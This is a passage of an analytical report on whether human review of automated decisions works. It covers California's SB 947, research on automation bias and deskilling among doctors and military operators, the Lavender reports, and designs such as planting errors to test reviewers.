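The British text is clearer than the EU's about nominal reviewers. The test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, according to the wording published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A manager who always follows a score would probably fail this test. But failing it has milder consequences than in the EU, because British law now permits most solely automated decisions.

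### California's law on dismissals

California's Senate Bill 947, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers a much narrower subject. It became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a human must also corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the human can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

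Corroboration is a stronger requirement than a signature, because the reviewer needs some evidence. Its weakness is that the reviewer may use the data that went into the system instead of personnel files, witness interviews or other supporting information.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example in which a program reads timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. The reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were legally protected leave, so the employer has to drop the case. But a reviewer who looked only at the timecards would find the same absences and could honestly confirm the program's result. An earlier version of the bill, analysed in June in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), required the reviewer to investigate independently, which would have been much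 more likely to uncover the leave.

The law puts the burden of proof on the employer, which is sensible because the employer has the records. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause mentions "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions but not terminations, apparently because of a drafting slip, so courts may have to decide whether it covers the dismissals that gave the law its nickname. An employee must also find out that the employer used a system, and an employer that denies relying primarily on one has no duty to send the notice.

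The fixed penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes four hours at $60 an hour, it costs $240, so an employer would save money by skipping reviews if it were penalized in fewer than 48% of cases. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, which makes skipping reviews riskier. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let workers sue for themselves.

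The law is narrow partly because a broader bill failed the previous year. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad and objected to its notice requirements for "even the most innocuous tools". That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Under the new law, a program can still reject every job applicant without a human reviewing any of them. Employers and unions can also agree to opt out if their contract provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

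### When a person signs without deciding

Suppose a program at a warehouse company recommends written warnings for slow or absent workers, and a manager signs 120 of them in an hour, or one every 30 seconds. In the EU, a worker could cite the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the program had made the decision. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the company to assign the review to a trained manager with the authority to refuse, but a manager with that training and authority could still sign each warning in 30 seconds. In California, she could use those 30 seconds to confirm that the timecards show the absences.

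The company's approval rate wouldn't show whether the manager was making the decisions. If 95 of every 100 recommendations are right, a manager who reads carefully will approve about 95, and one who reads nothing will approve 100. If the program improves until 999 in 1,000 are right, the two managers' approval rates will be almost identical. The SCHUFA test could cover both managers, since both follow the program nearly every time. Covering both is defensible because the worker's fate depends mainly on the program in either case, but it gives the company little reason to pay for a careful manager.

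The careful manager stops most of the wrong recommendations, and the other stops none. None of these laws explicitly requires an organisation to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. The AI Act does require an organisation to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If those logs recorded when a recommendation appeared and when the manager signed it, a regulator could at least see that she had taken 30 seconds.

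## How well human review works

Canada's directive, Utah's prescription pilot and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act all rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. Such rules protect people only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong and doesn't overrule it too often when it is right.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. A reviewer who catches half of these errors leaves 100, so the final error rate is 1%. But the reviewer will sometimes change a decision that was right. If that happens to just over 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, the reviewer creates about 100 new errors and cancels the whole benefit.

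The next table compares programs of different quality. The shares caught are invented, and they fall as the program improves.

| Program's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Share the reviewer catches | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| 2% | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |

People are still much better off with the best program, which leaves only 15 errors in 10,000 decisions after review. But the reviewer catches only five of the program's 20 errors, so review would do more harm than good if the reviewer also wrongly changed six of the 9,980 correct decisions. A more accurate program can even lead to more errors after review if the reviewer's attention falls quickly enough. If the program's error rate fell from 2% to 1.5% and the reviewer then caught only 20% of the errors instead of half, 120 errors would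 get through, compared with 100 before.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers make good AI answers worse. Medical Economics describes research in which AI did better than people, and having a person check its work made the results significantly worse than the AI's alone. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI by itself.

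### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the doctors the original recommendations and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

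Doctors given sound AI advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If those errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by about 28 points.

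The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It was also small, and few clinics would keep a system that was wrong in half of all cases. Still, flawed advice misled these doctors even though they had recently learned that such systems make mistakes, so training alone looks like a weak safeguard.

Experience helps more, but wrong AI suggestions can still lead very experienced reviewers to err more often than not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion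 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were with no advice. A threshold whose only consequence is "a doctor must review the result" may therefore add little protection when the AI is wrong, which is when the review is needed.

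### Rare errors and falling attention

Automation bias is likely to get worse as systems improve, because reviewers will encounter fewer errors. If a program is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who reads 100 cases a day encounters two errors a day on average. At 0.2% the reviewer encounters one a week, and at 0.02% one every ten weeks. Like the dermatologist who rarely finds a mistake, the reviewer could easily stop checking for errors.

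Careful checking also becomes harder to justify as errors become rarer. If a proper check takes six minutes and finds every error, an employer pays for five hours of work per error found when the error rate is 2%, and for 50 hours when it is 0.2%. A manager who looks only at these costs will shorten the check.

Research supports this account. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An experiment cited in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) also found physical evidence of lower attention. Doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, when AI was marking possible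 growths for them.

A capability threshold that requires human review above a certain level of performance therefore brings in reviewers at about the point where they start to find a smaller share of the errors. Such a threshold can still be useful, since the remaining errors may be serious, but a regulator can't assume that a reviewer who worked well with last year's model will work as well with this year's.

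### Loss of skill

A reviewer who is paying attention may still miss an error because they are out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

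Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. That is a drop of six percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. Even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, but the difference from 28.4% could be due to chance.

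The AI may not have caused the drop. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the heavier workload could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this. The patients may also have differed, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Still, the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

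A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

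| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, and neither group was clearly better or worse once they no longer had it.

The studies may be consistent with each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, a hospital could restore its doctors' skills by taking the AI away for a while. But reviewers work with the AI every day, which makes them much more like the Polish doctors. A hospital that counts on nurses to take over when its triage program fails would also need them to be in practice already, because it couldn't wait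 weeks for their skills to return. The evidence is strong enough to justify testing reviewers without the system from time to time, though it is too thin to predict how much skill a given group will lose.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each, and the picture hid some of the plane's features. After they answered, a "team member" recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, how well tested it was, and whether the recommendation was right.

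People who received AI advice had a 20% chance of switching their answer if they knew the least about AI, 25% if they had a moderate background in it, and 16% if they had the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most likely to rely too heavily on AI, because they don't yet know its limits.

The figures need care because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Most participants were also poor at the task. The average score in five practice rounds without time pressure was 2.65, and guessing would have given 2.5. Somebody who can't tell the planes apart loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how many errors a trained operator would let through.

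Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets switched in 14% of rounds and the civilians in 23%. (The text gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%.) The cadets switched nearly twice as often when their adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still in progress, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

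This is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training may explain it, though they say they can't prove that. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right during practice and the civilians 52%, so they had more reason to trust their own answers. If skill at the task is what protects people from bad advice, a course on AI won't replace it, and the loss of skill among experienced reviewers becomes a bigger worry.

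People can also die when operators trust a system too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. A rule that encouraged operators to override their systems more often would make this kind of mistake more likely.

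### The Lavender reports

The best-known claims about human review in an actual war concern Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects with little human oversight. His account relies on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), whom he doesn't name.

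One of these unnamed sources said the staff were often only a "rubber stamp". According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the source claimed that they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Officers reportedly didn't have to examine the program's reasons or the raw intelligence. Abraham's sources also claimed that an early check of a sample found that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

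The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one, and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the account of reviews that lasted seconds, calling it "likely incorrect". Citing another press report from 2024, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. Outsiders can't settle which version is right without the military's own records.

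The disagreement affects what a rule should require. If the unnamed officers are right, the review could hardly have worked. Suppose 100 names in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and five of those 100 people are women. Checking that each target is male would remove five errors and leave 95. If Kahn and colleagues are right, more attentive reviewers would have changed little, because commanders had already decided how much doubt to tolerate. In that case, a limit on that doubt would have done more than a longer review.

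On either account people authorised the strikes, so the 20-second check, if it happened, would count as human approval.

### When the reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Reviewers in government offices may face a different problem, a faulty method that no single file reveals. If Australia had required an officer to approve every Robodebt claim, a conscientious officer who saw only the figures in the file could still have approved the claim, because the arithmetic was correct. The agency could then have assured claimants that a person had reviewed each debt.

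The researcher Ben Green argued in a 2022 article on human oversight of government algorithms that people are mostly unable to do the job that oversight rules give them, and that the rules therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a program with known faults because an official will supposedly correct them. When the official doesn't, that person tends to be blamed rather than whoever chose the program.

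The argument is persuasive for a case like Robodebt, but it goes too far if it means that reviewers are useless. In Utah, doctors wanted more information for 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, so their review had some effect, at least in the early months. A caseworker can also call an applicant and learn something that isn't in any database. If lawmakers simply removed the requirement for a human, people with unusual circumstances would lose that chance to explain them.

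Green would keep human oversight, but he wants an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have its say before the agency could go ahead. The agency is the right party to bear this burden. It could get the evidence with a test like the trial in Pakistan, by giving its caseworkers a set of files in which the program's recommendation is sometimes wrong and counting how many they correct. Caseworkers could do better or worse than the doctors did, because they often have documents they can check but may also have hundreds of files waiting.

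### Designs that improve review

The simplest improvement is to give reviewers more time for each case, which an organisation can do by reviewing fewer cases. Spending six minutes on each of 10,000 decisions takes 1,000 hours. In the same time, reviewers could spend half an hour on each of the 2,000 decisions that could do the most harm. Somebody would still have to check a random sample of the other 8,000, in case the program was failing there.

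Reviewers also need the power to reject a recommendation, in practice as well as on paper. If a clerk has to write a page to reject a recommendation but only has to click to accept it, the procedure encourages acceptance. Military habits can have the same effect. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that involved American Patriot missiles and killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings.

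Another design makes reviewers record their own judgement before they see the program's. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently. The participants in the aircraft experiments all gave a first judgement, and many still changed their answers. But a record of first judgements lets a hospital count how often its doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis after reading a wrong one. The drawback is that the doctor does the whole job each time, as the triage nurse does as an operator, so the program saves no work.

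*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving reasons for a program's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. People also defer more to a program when its answer is hard to check, according to the paper, so an explanation is most useful if it points to something the reviewer can look up, such as the payslip behind an income figure.

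Warnings about particular cases show more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings were averaged from three other language models, which means that much of the help came from machines. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it might check the advice even less closely.

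Offices could also plant errors in everyday work. Adding three false recommendations to every 100 real ones would raise the number of errors a reviewer meets from about two to about five, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking. The office would also learn what share of the planted errors the reviewer catches, which can't be learned from approval rates. It would have to plant a fairly large number to estimate that share precisely. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

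The false recommendations must resemble the program's real failures, including omitted symptoms or documents. The office has to withdraw any that get through before they affect anyone. An army couldn't plant false targets in live operations, so it would have to use exercises, where operators may be more alert than usual. The method is cheap enough for a benefits office or a hospital that a regulator could require it and set a minimum share that reviewers must catch. If reviewers caught fewer, the organisation would have to slow the work down, narrow the program's role or stop counting the review as a safeguard.
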